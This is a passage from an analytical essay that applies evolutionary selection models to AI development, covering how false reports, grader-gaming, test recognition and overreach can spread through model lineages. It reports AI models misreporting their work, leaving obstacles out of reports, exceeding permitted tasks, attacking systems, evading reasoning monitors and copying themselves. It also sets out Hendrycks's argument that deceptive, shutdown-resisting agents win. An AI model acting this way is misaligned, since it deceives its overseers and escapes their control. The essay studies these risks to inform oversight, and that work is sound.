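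The same reasoning gives the rate at which a lineage accumulates quirks. If each new candidate has a 20% chance of picking up a new neutral quirk, a single-parent lineage gains an average of two in ten generations, and the chance of gaining at least one is 89%. In the long run, a large population accumulates quirks at the same rate, because it produces more of them in each generation but each one has a proportionally smaller chance of fixation. A laboratory can't reduce the rate by testing more candidates on the same benchmark. It would have to cause fewer quirks in training, test for them, or remove them afterwards.

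### When selection outweighs drift

Most traits that matter will have some effect on the score. Population geneticists measure the effect with the selection coefficient, s. If s is 0.05, carriers of the trait leave on average 5% more successors than non-carriers. In 1962, the population geneticist Motoo Kimura published a formula for the probability u that a trait reaches fixation when it starts in a fraction p of the population. For haploid organisms it is:

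u = (1 − e^(−2N_e s p)) / (1 − e^(−2N_e s))

If a trait starts in 20% of the population and s = 0.05, the formula gives it an 86% chance of fixation at an effective size of 100. At an effective size of 5, the chance is 24%, barely more than the 20% for a neutral trait. For a trait that lowers the score, with s = −0.05 and the same starting frequency, the chance is about 0.03% at an effective size of 100 and 16% at an effective size of 5. A population with few parents can therefore easily end up with traits that lower the score.

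This is the basis of the common rule that selection outweighs drift when N_e times s is well above 1. The product is 5 in the first example and 0.25 in the second.

The rule works badly for a laboratory that picks one winner. Kimura's formula treats evolution as the sum of many small shifts, so it needs a reasonably large population and a small s. Choosing a single parent moves a trait from 20% of the candidates to all or none of them in one step. If each carrier is four times as likely to win as each non-carrier, s = 3. Among 100 candidates, the 20 carriers then have a combined weight of 80, the same as the 80 non-carriers, so the chance that a carrier wins is 50%. Kimura's formula with N_e = 1 would give 70%.

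A small N_e also does not mean that chance decided the outcome. In a large natural population, a single trait usually has little influence on N_e. In the laboratory, selection itself reduces N_e to 1, whether the laboratory picks the winner by score or by lottery. If only carriers of the trait can pass the test, a carrier is certain to win even though N_e is 1. For single-parent rounds, it is better to directly calculate the probability that the winner has the trait.

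Luck also affects who becomes a parent when scores are noisy. Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues (2026), in *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest*, simulated populations in which each individual inherits its parent's quality with a small random change. The individuals with the highest scores become parents, where a score is quality plus random noise. Parents pass on their quality but not the luck in their scores. In a population of 100,000, reducing the number of parents made quality rise faster up to a point. Beyond that, stricter selection slowed progress, because the few winners were increasingly those with lucky scores and the population lost many of its best members.

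Talyigás and colleagues measured effective size as the average number of generations back to the most recent common ancestor of two individuals, and found that it was far smaller than the census size. By this measure, a line with one parent per generation has an effective size of 1, because any two candidates share a parent. The formula above gives the same value.

That threshold doesn't carry over directly to a laboratory with 100 candidates, because the analysis assumes a very large population and a constant supply of random changes. But the mechanism should apply to AI benchmarks, where the same model can score differently on two attempts. Selecting a single parent is the strictest possible choice. Keeping several would preserve some good candidates that scored poorly by chance, and repeating the test on each candidate would reduce the noise.

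### New variation after each round

When only one candidate becomes a parent, its 100 successors begin as identical copies. They differ only if the developers train them on different data, change their code or use different random seeds. The next round can select only on these new differences. The constant advantage of 6 percentage points in the first section's ten-generation calculation therefore requires every round of training to produce candidates that differ as much in their false reports as the first 100 did.

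If training does keep producing the same quirk, a lineage gets many chances to acquire it. Suppose the quirk appears afresh in 20 of every 100 candidates, and once a winner has it, all successors inherit it and nobody removes it. A neutral quirk then has an 11% chance of staying out of the lineage for ten rounds (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times). For a quirk that makes a candidate four times as likely to win, the chance is about 0.1%.

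Selection can't remove a trait that every candidate has, or restore a useful one that every candidate has lost, until a candidate that differs in that trait appears. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) compares this to Muller's ratchet, a process in organisms that reproduce without sex. Once every member of such a population has lost something, no copy remains to rebuild it from, so losses accumulate.

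AI developers can recover a lost trait from old models kept on disk, a remedy that few organisms have. A loss is permanent only if the developers deleted every model that still had the trait, or if nobody notices the loss. An old model lacks what its descendants have learned, but merging it with a newer one might combine their strengths.

### Merging several parents

Merging combines two or more trained models into one, usually by averaging their weights. The new model therefore has more than one parent, much as in sexual reproduction. Without merging, two useful traits that arise in different candidates have to compete, and a laboratory that keeps only one candidate loses the other's trait. Merging can put both traits in one successor. Biologists call the resulting faster adaptation the Fisher–Muller effect.

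Gilestro tested this on language models by training three specialists from the same base model, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. With a base model of 0.5 billion parameters, the merged model answered 65% of all questions correctly, against 59% for the best specialist. With a base model of 7 billion parameters, it answered 87% correctly, against 81%. On deliberately harder tasks, however, a model made by averaging the three specialists scored 41%, no better than the best specialist. Keeping all three and sending each question to the right specialist scored 50%.

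Averaging parents' weights dilutes changes that only some of them have learned. If only one of five parents has learned an adjustment, the average contains one fifth of it. Nineteenth-century critics of Darwin raised the same problem. They assumed that offspring are a blend of their parents, so a rare advantage would shrink with every cross.

Merging may help with unwanted quirks by diluting them. In the laboratory's case, picking one parent gives a 20% chance that the successor has the quirk at full strength. Merging five parents with independent quirks raises the chance that at least one has it to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, but if only one does, the merged model gets about a fifth of the weight adjustment that causes it. Merging changes much less when the parents come from the same lineage, because they tend to share their quirks. A model's behaviour also doesn't change in proportion to its weights,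 so a fifth of the adjustment could produce almost none of the quirk or a good deal of it.

A merge of five parents is a single model, so if the laboratory bases its whole next generation on it, the successors start out identical, just as they do with one parent. To get different successors, the laboratory would have to make many merges in different proportions. Gilestro tried a version of this, in which a program tested several merges and kept the best. On hard tasks, this method beat a merge with preset proportions in every repetition of the experiment.

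Repeated merging can also do damage. In another experiment, Gilestro followed three lineages for six generations. Each lineage learned one new skill per generation, and all of them had met the same six skills by the end. The accuracies below are averages over the six skills:

| Rule for merging | Accuracy after six generations |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 80% |
| Merge only if the result scores better than the unmerged parent | 79% |
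| Merge every time with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 66% |
| Merge every time with another lineage | 27% |

The lineages that always merged with one another kept pace for three generations and then collapsed. Conflicting conventions caused part of the decline. One skill required the answers "yes" or "no" and another required "1" or "2" for a similar choice, and a merged model can't follow both conventions on the same question. But when Gilestro moved the conflicting skills to the start or the end of the sequence, the collapse came late in both cases, and in one of them it began before the conflicting skills had arrived. Something else that grows with each generation must therefore affect the timing. It could be the amount of training the added weights have received or the number of skills they hold, but the experiment couldn't separate the two.

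The lineages that could refuse a merge led early on but finished level with those that never merged. Adding selection, by replacing the worst lineage with a copy of the best after each generation, didn't change that. Merging therefore combined skills sooner without raising the final level, at least where every lineage was going to learn every skill anyway. The experiment used one small base model and three repetitions, so the percentages may not carry over to large models.

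Before merging two models, developers can ask both the same questions and count how often they disagree. Across 39 pairs of specialist models, pairs that disagreed more tended to lose more accuracy after merging (a rank correlation of 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match). The distance between the parents' weights had no detectable relationship with the loss of accuracy.

Gilestro describes merging as a mainstream practice, with thousands of merged models in public collections, but Laufer and colleagues found that merges were considerably rarer on Hugging Face than other kinds of derivative. The single-parent calculations therefore describe most open-weight models with recorded ancestry more closely.

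## Who decides which AI systems are copied

The invented laboratory picks each parent by benchmark score alone. In real development, programs, company staff, customers and investors all choose among models, by different criteria. Some of their choices determine which system the next one descends from, while others affect only how many copies of a finished system run. A system can run in millions of copies without leaving a successor.

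### Six selectors

| Selector | When it acts | What it rewards | Effect on descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | During development | High scores on tasks that a program can grade | Often pick the parent directly |
| Research agents | Before and between experiments | Ideas that look promising to the agent | Decide which variants exist at all |
| Release committees | After training, before sale | Useful models within set limits on danger and misbehaviour | Decide what goes on sale, which may differ from what becomes a parent |
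| Customers | After release | Good work at a low price | Pay for some lines of models and not others |
| Investors | When a company raises money | Revenue and expected growth | Decide which companies can afford a next model |
| Open-weight users | After download | Fit with their own tasks and hardware | Choose the parents of derivative models |

Benchmarks have the most direct influence, especially in automated searches. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of its earlier versions, picks one as a parent, has a language model rewrite it and tests the result. The philosopher Maarten Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that scores on two sets of programming tasks largely determine which versions become parents. People chose those tasks, and the program applies them in each round.

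A research agent can also select among versions of itself. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) describes an agent called Continual Harness that revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it works, and can update its model during the same run. If an agent like this judged its revisions by its own reports of success, revisions that made it overrate its work would be more likely to be kept.

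Release committees look at more than task scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, whether it deceives users about its coding work and how it behaves in realistic workplaces, along with evaluations by two outside groups. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI also built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

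That is a large improvement in a trait OpenAI had learned to look for. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the attacks happened only in simulation. The two tests have different set-ups, so their results are compatible, but they suggest that a good result on one kind of overreach is weak evidence about another.

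Customers see prices, published scores and their own results. At GPT-6.2 Astra's launch, OpenAI advertised a score 5.5 percentage points above Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. A customer will notice if a spreadsheet they paid for never arrives, but a false claim that someone checked its figures is harder to notice because finding out may take as long as doing the work.

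Investors choose among companies rather than individual models, so all of a company's models gain or lose together, whatever their individual faults. Open-weight users select models directly, and each can choose which ones to copy, as a breeder chooses which animals to breed. But the original developer can't take back a copy that someone has downloaded.

People therefore have a good deal of control over which systems get copied, at least until they publish the weights. This doesn't automatically give them control over unwanted traits. The invented laboratory had complete control over copying, but false reports still spread because it never measured them.

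### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Hendrycks argues that companies and governments that hand more work to AI agents will outcompete those that hold back, so they will keep handing over more. In his scenario, people check an agent's work carefully at first. After months without needing to correct it, they stop checking to save time.

The second premise is that agents vary, because many organisations adapt them to many purposes and place different limits on them. For example, one organisation may tell its agent never to break the law, while another may only tell it not to get caught.

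Then comes retention, Hendrycks's word for inheritance. Companies with weaker designs copy the more capable ones.

The last premise is that agents with weaker constraints do better. An agent that can break the law has more options than one that can't, which gives it an advantage whenever breaking the law is useful and nobody finds out. Hendrycks concludes that the agents that spread most will tend to deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off. He calls these traits selfish. Among animals, shared genes between relatives and the exchange of favours limit selfishness, but he doubts that either would restrain advanced AI systems in their dealings with humans.

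The candidates and lineages described so far make variation and retention hard to dispute. Most of the disagreement is about the last premise. Breaking a rule helps an agent spread only if the people who decide what to copy don't notice or don't care. If they notice and object, they won't copy the agent. Hendrycks's argument is therefore much more convincing for hidden traits than for visible ones. The competition premise matters too, because a company that drops its checks turns visible traits into hidden ones.

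In his scenario, AI systems also modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour. Lines of trained models go through perhaps half a dozen rounds a year, so people have weeks between rounds to look for a fault.

### The reply from domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but object that these are a bare minimum that very different processes can meet. They use Godfrey-Smith's later framework, "Darwinian spaces", which places evolving populations on several scales, such as how faithfully traits are copied and how far success depends on an individual's own features. A population can be a textbook case of natural selection on some scales and a marginal one on others.

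AI development is a marginal case on at least three of them. Engineers can replace a whole component with something designed from scratch, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent merge, leaving fewer separate lineages to select among. Most important for Boudry and Friederich, engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it.

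They compare this to domestication, in which people control reproduction and choose for traits they like. Human Progress argues that a dog that attacks a human usually doesn't get to breed. People have also bred some dogs for aggression, which shows that the outcome depends on what the breeder wants. Developers can choose AI systems for obedience in the same way, so fierce competition doesn't have to produce selfish systems if the winners are the ones people find useful and safe.

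This is a good answer to the claim that selection favours selfishness as such, but it is less convincing about side effects. A breeder can see a dog bite, but someone who chooses a model for its benchmark score won't see its false reports unless they look for them. Farm breeders have also ended up with traits they never wanted. Boudry himself says that the pressure to make AI systems helpful has made some of them annoyingly sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and agree with them too readily. That trait seems to have developed because selectors rewarded it.

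Borrowing between companies lets a developer replace a faulty part with a better one, but it can also spread a fault in a popular dataset or training recipe to several lineages at once.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They use "evolvable AI" to mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. The abstract distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens.

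One example of an ecosystem is Tierra, an experiment in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time inside a computer. Parasites appeared among the programs even though nobody scored them. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and colleagues accept that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely. But they want that control to be centralised and "absolute and complete", in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where one of them works.

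The proposed controls on self-copying AI systems are so demanding because any measure that is less than fully effective would select for the systems that get around it. Antibiotics that kill most bacteria similarly leave the resistant ones to multiply.

This could happen quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a security sweep deletes 99% of ordinary self-copying programs but only half of a rare evasive type, and the survivors then copy themselves back to the original number. Each sweep multiplies the ratio of evasive to ordinary programs by 50. If one program in 10,000 is evasive at the start, about 20% are evasive after two sweeps and 93% after three.

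The claim matters for breeders as well, because every test is an imperfect control. Suppose that among the laboratory's 100 candidates, ten make false reports whenever it pays, two make them only when nobody is testing, and 88 are honest. Making false reports quadruples a candidate's chance of winning. A new test for honesty removes the ten before the laboratory picks its winner:

| Type of winner | Chance without the test | Chance with the test |
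|---|---|---|
| Makes false reports openly | 29% | 0% |
| Makes false reports only when untested | 6% | 8% |
| Honest | 65% | 92% |

The test cuts the chance of a dishonest winner from 35% to 8%. It also makes the hidden type slightly more likely to win, because it removes some of that type's strongest rivals. If training produces the same mixture of candidates afresh in every round, the chance that a dishonest candidate wins at least once in ten rounds falls from 99% to 58%. In this example, selection for evasion offsets only a small part of the test's benefit. It would offset much more if training also taught the open type to hide.

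Müller and colleagues have a second objection to the comparison with domestic animals. People bred cattle for milk and dogs for fur colour, and neither trait made the animals harder to control. But people select AI systems for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets humans stay in charge. Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades, and that these programs now far outplay every human but are no harder to control.

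The example does show that a system can be capable without being disobedient. But a chess program has little chance to acquire the faults in question, because it can only move pieces and can't improve its score with a false report. An agent that writes code, uses tools and describes its own work has many more ways to earn credit for something its developers didn't want.

They also argue that Boudry and Friederich assume a single breeder. Even if a company selects for docility, platforms may later select for engagement, attackers for offensive ability and markets for an early launch. Boudry replies that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders. Medieval farmers had no central programme either, and their varied preferences produced many kinds of crops and dogs. On this view, having many selectors makes it less likely that all AI systems will converge on one dangerous type.

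Selectors' preferences can cancel out where they differ, but nearly all the selectors in the first table reward work that appears finished. Selection by benchmarks, customers and investors would therefore favor a trait that makes unfinished work look finished, even if these selectors differ on other matters.

### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry condensed his objections into a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, which PNAS published in the summer of 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but argued that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded in July with *Reply to Boudry*.

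Their most relevant point is that testing of complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic". In biology, an organism's phenotype is its observable traits, as opposed to its genes. Developers can watch what a model does but can't read from its weights everything it might do, so they may miss rare and catastrophic failures even when they control every act of copying.

If a model does something disastrous in one task out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing it. Developers would need to test about 300,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Those tasks would also have to resemble the situations in which the failure occurs, which the developers may not know.

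In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that developers will probably see only the surface features of AI systems, and that this carries some risk. He adds that all breeders were in the same position until recently. People turned wolves into dogs without knowing any genetics.

His comparison shows that selection on visible behaviour can achieve a lot. But some AI models show signs of recognising tests, whereas a dog doesn't know when a breeder is judging it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, selection on test results may favour good behaviour in tests without much improving behaviour elsewhere.

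Müller and colleagues hold that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it comes from evolution or from training, but Boudry thinks that current models only appear to deceive. A moth's misleading wing patterns affect how many copies of its genes there will be, so the moth has something at stake. Boudry argues that a deployed language model has no such stake, because its future copying doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

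For a chatbot in conversation with one user, that is largely right. It is less clear in automated development, where a grader's verdict can determine whether a candidate becomes a parent. The false reports in the invented laboratory spread because they earned credit, and they would have spread whether or not the model had any goal. Boudry's own standard for a Darwinian account is that deceptiveness is heritable and useful where selection takes place, and that deceptive systems outcompete honest ones over many generations. Developers could measure directly whether this happens.

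He doubts that they would find it, because AI companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it. The fall from 48% to 0% on OpenAI's test fits that account, but only for the form of overreach that the test measured.

The rest of the exchange is about how urgently regulation is needed. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction, or by exploiting flaws in other computers. They concede that evolution didn't produce this ability, but they think it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. They call for regulation now on the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about a grave harm is no reason to delay. Boudry replies that countries have followed the same principle in forgoing useful technologies such as nuclear power, and that many people have died as a result. He still supports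 a ban on releasing self-copying agents. The ban would prevent a loss of control over copying, but developers would still have the separate problem of traits they can't see.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests, it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back.

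The model was less prone to "model laziness", which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* describes as a tendency to give up when a task becomes hard. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off, and according to Mint, the company had to choose between a more persistent model and one that stayed within its authority.

This looks like a correlated trait. A model that persists through obstacles may also keep going when it should have stopped to ask. Gradient training that rewards finished tasks could instead have raised both traits within a single run, without selection among candidates.

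Control worked at the release stage. OpenAI tested for the unwanted behaviour, saw it and gave up a launch planned for the following month. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Hendrycks's premise about competition, but it is weak evidence about how companies usually behave, because it is a single decision made while the company was already under scrutiny for its agents' break-ins.

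A model that is never released can still be the parent of later models. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the model fell short of OpenAI's safety standards. OpenAI won't sell the model, but it could still train a later one from its weights. Jain told reporters that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models that it releases to users, which suggests that the bar is lower for models it uses in other ways.

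How much this matters depends on where the fault arose. If post-training produced it, OpenAI could avoid it by going back to the base model and training it differently. If it came from pretraining data, or from a recipe or grader that OpenAI used again, it could reappear in the next model. It could also reappear if transcripts of the shelved model's work entered a later model's training data.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. According to the passages of its system card that Mowshowitz quotes, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly for a similar fault. GPT-6.2 Astra may have inherited the fault, or the same pressure to finish tasks may have produced it a second time, and the version numbers don't show which.

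To remedy this kind of uncertainty, Rana and Singh propose requiring developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, stored memories, merged models and the reward models that score answers during training. An auditor could then check whether a model that failed its release tests had contributed to a later one, and test the later model for the same fault.

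## How strongly AI development selects

When someone selects the best of the existing AI candidates, its lead over the rest grows with the number of candidates, but slowly. A laboratory that tests 10,000 candidates instead of 10 selects only about two and a half times as strongly.

### The expected best of n candidates

Geneticists measure the strength of selection by the selection intensity, i. It is the average score of the chosen parents minus the average score of all candidates, in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread around an average). If a laboratory keeps only the best of n candidates, i is the expected gap between the highest score and the average, in the same units.

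Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, and count each score in standard deviations from the average. One candidate scores below x with probability Φ(x), so all n of them do with probability Φ(x)^n. The rate at which this probability grows with x is the distribution of the highest score, nφ(x)Φ(x)^(n−1), where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. Averaging x over that distribution gives the intensity:

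i = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

A few lines of code can evaluate the integral. The code in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) returns twice this value, which is the expected distance from the lowest score to the highest. In *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) recommend approximating the integral with (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)^4 for up to 100 million candidates.

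| Candidates | Selection intensity, i | Added by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 |

The intensity i rises slowly with the number of candidates because high scores quickly become rare in a normal distribution. About one candidate in 740 scores more than 3 standard deviations above the average, one in 32,000 more than 4, and one in 3.5 million more than 5. The share scoring more than x standard deviations above the average shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), so finding one such candidate takes about e^(x²/2) candidates, and the best of n lies near √(2 ln n). *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives this expression as an upper bound on i. For 1,000 candidates the bound is 3.72. Even 30,000 distinct candidates, as many as the agents on Anthropic's platform, would raise i only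 to 4.12.

Keeping more parents weakens selection only a little. The five best of 100 candidates average 2.02 standard deviations above the mean. A laboratory that builds equal shares of its next generation from these five models, instead of using only the best one, loses a fifth of the selection intensity but raises its effective population size from 1 to about 5.

Animal breeders usually calculate selection intensity from the share of a large herd that they keep. Groen Kennisnet's *9.5.1 Appendix*, part of a Dutch breeding textbook, lists an intensity of 2.665 for keeping the best 1%. The best member of a group of 100 averages slightly less because about 37% of such groups contain no members of the population's top 1%.

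Real scores also have a ceiling. If 15 of the 100 candidates solve every task on a benchmark, the score can't separate them. The laboratory then has to choose among the 15 in some other way, and the selection intensity is only about 1.5.

### Stages and rounds

Selection intensities from several stages add if each stage acts on new differences. Suppose a team tests ten recipes, takes the best, trains ten models from it with different random numbers, and keeps the best model. Each stage gains 1.54 standard deviations of the variation at that stage. If recipes and random numbers cause equally large differences, the total gain is 2.18 standard deviations of the combined spread. Picking the best of 20 unrelated candidates also takes 20 tests but gains only 1.87.

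A second stage that reuses the first stage's scores adds nothing. If a team picks the ten best of 100 models and then the best of those ten by the same score, it has picked the best of 100.

Gains from successive rounds of selection add up if training creates new variation after each round. Ten rounds with 100 candidates each can gain up to 25 standard deviations if successors inherit everything that made their parent better. A single round with 1,000 candidates takes the same number of tests but gains 3.24 standard deviations.

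The number of generations therefore matters far more than the number of candidates in each. A team that compares two versions of a prompt every day accumulates 206 standard deviations of selection in a year. A company that makes 6.5 releases a year and chooses each from 1,000 candidates accumulates 21. The standard deviations differ in size, though, since two versions of a prompt may behave much more alike than two models.

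### How noise wastes selection

Part of any benchmark score is luck, and successors don't inherit luck. Breeders have the same problem when they judge a cow by one year's milk. The formula in Groen Kennisnet's *9.6 Selection response* allows for it:

gain = i × r × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the quality the breeder wants to improve, and r, the accuracy, is the correlation between that quality and the score. If r is 0.5, selection improves the quality half as much as it would with a perfectly accurate score.

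Suppose the 100 candidates' true success rates average 60% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A test of 400 independent tasks adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so r is 0.63. The winner will score about 7.9 points above the average, but its true success rate will be only 3.2 points above it. More than half of its lead comes from luck and will disappear on a retest.

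| Candidates | Tasks per candidate | Accuracy, r | True gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 0.63 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.63 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 0.93 | 4.7 |

In this example, longer tests help more than extra candidates. The last two rows both need 400,000 task attempts, but the second row also requires training 900 more models.

The winner is also unlikely to be the best candidate. Simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* show that score and quality must correlate at about 0.91 for the top scorer among 100 candidates to be the best of them half the time. With ten candidates, a correlation of 0.78 is enough. But a laboratory that misses the best candidate can still gain a lot, because the winner's average quality keeps rising with the number of candidates.

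In the gain formula, harder selection always increases the gain, since i × r × σ grows with i however small r is. But the formula covers only one round and leaves out the long-run slowdown that Talyigás and colleagues found under very strict selection. They worked out mathematically the point at which harder selection starts to slow adaptation. In a very large population, the individual with the best inherited quality always becomes a parent if the number of parents is above a certain threshold. Below that threshold it never does, because others with slightly lower quality and exceptional luck outscore it.

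The critical number of parents depends on the size of the noise relative to the new inherited differences that arise each round. If the noise is smaller than these differences, there is no critical number, and a handful of parents gives the fastest progress. If the noise is three times as large, the critical number is the square root of the population, or 100 parents in a population of 10,000.

If the laboratory tested each candidate on only about 67 tasks, it would have that much noise, and the square root rule would give ten parents instead of one. With 400 tasks, the same analysis gives about two. These numbers are rough guides at best, because the formula assumes a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than the bell curve, and simulated populations approach its predictions very slowly as they grow.

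### The differential on an unwanted trait

Selection on a score also moves any trait that tends to go with it. Let ρ be the correlation between the trait and the score across candidates, and σ the standard deviation of the trait. If both follow normal distributions, candidates that score x standard deviations above the average have, on average, ρx standard deviations more of the trait. The winner's score is i standard deviations above the average, so the selection differential on the trait is:

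S = i·ρ·σ

If the running example has 100 candidates and a correlation of 0.1 between the score and the rate of false reports, S is 2.51 × 0.1, or about 0.25 standard deviations. If the candidates' rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the winner's rate is 1.25 points higher than the average candidate's. With the same spread, the 6-point excess in the first section would need a correlation of about 0.48, so that example assumed quite strong selection on the unwanted trait.

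In a single round, a correlation of 0.1 has little effect. The winner has more of the trait than the average candidate 60% of the time, compared with 50% for an unrelated trait. But the effect adds up over many rounds, while chance differences tend to average out. If successors inherit the trait in full and nobody corrects it, the line has a 79% chance of having more of the trait than it started with after ten rounds, and a 99% chance after a hundred.

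Such correlations can arise when a grader rewards the wrong thing, such as a confident report or agreement with the person rating the answer.

A trait can also share a cause with real ability, as overreach and persistence may have in GPT-6.1 Astra. Even a perfect grader wouldn't remove that correlation, because persistent candidates really do finish more tasks.

Better tests can make the side effect larger. In the earlier example, moving from 400 to 4,000 tasks reduced noise and raised the accuracy from 0.63 to 0.93. If the grader has the same flaw on every task, the same reduction in noise raises a correlation of 0.1 between the test score and the unwanted trait to about 0.15.

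The value of 0.1 is an assumption. The measurements described below concern answers written by one model, so they don't give ρ for unwanted traits across candidate models. A laboratory also couldn't easily measure such a weak correlation in one round. Among 100 candidates, an unrelated trait typically has a correlation of about 0.1 with the score, positive or negative, by chance. The laboratory would need about 400 candidates for a true correlation of 0.1 to be two standard errors from zero.

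### Why the correlation can change among the top scores

A correlation describes all the candidates, but selection keeps only the highest scorers. With 100 candidates, the winner's score is in the top 1% of possible candidates 63% of the time. If the trait and the score are related differently among the highest scorers than among candidates overall, S = i·ρ·σ can be badly wrong.

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 finds a way to tamper with the test and scores 5 standard deviations above the average. Tampering then has a correlation of about 0.16 with the score. The formula puts the chance that the winner is a tamperer at 1.3% for 100 candidates and 1.7% for 1,000. The actual chances are close to 9.5% and 63%, the shares of rounds that include a tamperer, because a tamperer almost always wins when there is one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns of this problem in selection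 among a model's answers, where having more answers makes it easier to find one that exploits the grader's errors.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out how the winner's true quality changes as the number of candidates grows. They treat a score as true quality, which has an upper limit, plus an error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare:

| Errors in the score | True quality of the winner as candidates multiply |
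|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising towards the maximum |
| Laplace | Rises, then levels off |
| Heavy-tailed, with rare but enormous errors | Can rise at first, but returns to the average |
| Normal, but largest for poor candidates | Can fall below the average |

An extreme score comes from high quality, a large error or both. If errors are normally distributed, their probability falls so fast with size that high quality remains the more likely explanation. If errors have heavy tails, an enormous error is almost as likely as a slightly smaller one, so the score no longer distinguishes good candidates from bad ones.

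The last row of the table may be the most relevant to AI systems. A candidate that tries to fool the grader will sometimes score very badly and sometimes very well, so its scores vary more than those of a candidate that does the work. The very highest scores can then come mostly from candidates that try to fool the grader, even if doing so lowers their average score.

Gui and colleagues prove that a fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores has almost no effect until someone chooses among roughly 1,000 candidates. Good results with 100 candidates per round are therefore weak evidence that rounds with 10,000 will also go well.

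### Measurements of reward overoptimisation

The main evidence comes from best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a reward model picks one. A reward model is a grader that developers train to predict which answers people prefer. A flawed grader should affect the choice in a similar way when the candidates are whole AI systems instead of answers.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured reward overoptimisation, in which selecting too hard by an imperfect reward model makes results worse. They used one fixed reward model in place of human judges and trained other models to imitate it. As they selected harder by an imitation's score, the fixed model's score first rose and then fell. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), their main figure shows a gap between the two scores for every size of reward model,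 with both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used this set-up again with newer models to study how much useful selection a grader can support. Their judge had 70 billion parameters, and the imitations had 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They trained each imitation on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of two answers, then used it to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions.

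For each imitation, they recorded the highest average score the judge gave to its choices. This peak grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The fit was very close for the smallest imitation (R² of 0.99, where 1 is perfect), and the pattern held when they added noise that reversed about a third of the comparisons.

Better graders therefore bring diminishing returns, just as extra candidates do. Aouad and colleagues conclude that this kind of selection behaves like choosing among normal draws using noisy comparisons, which supports using the normal model for a rough estimate. Their theory also implies that the number of candidates worth testing grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons the grader is based on. Testing more candidates than that risks exploiting the grader's errors. However, the judge was itself a model, so the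 experiment can't detect faults that would fool the judge too.

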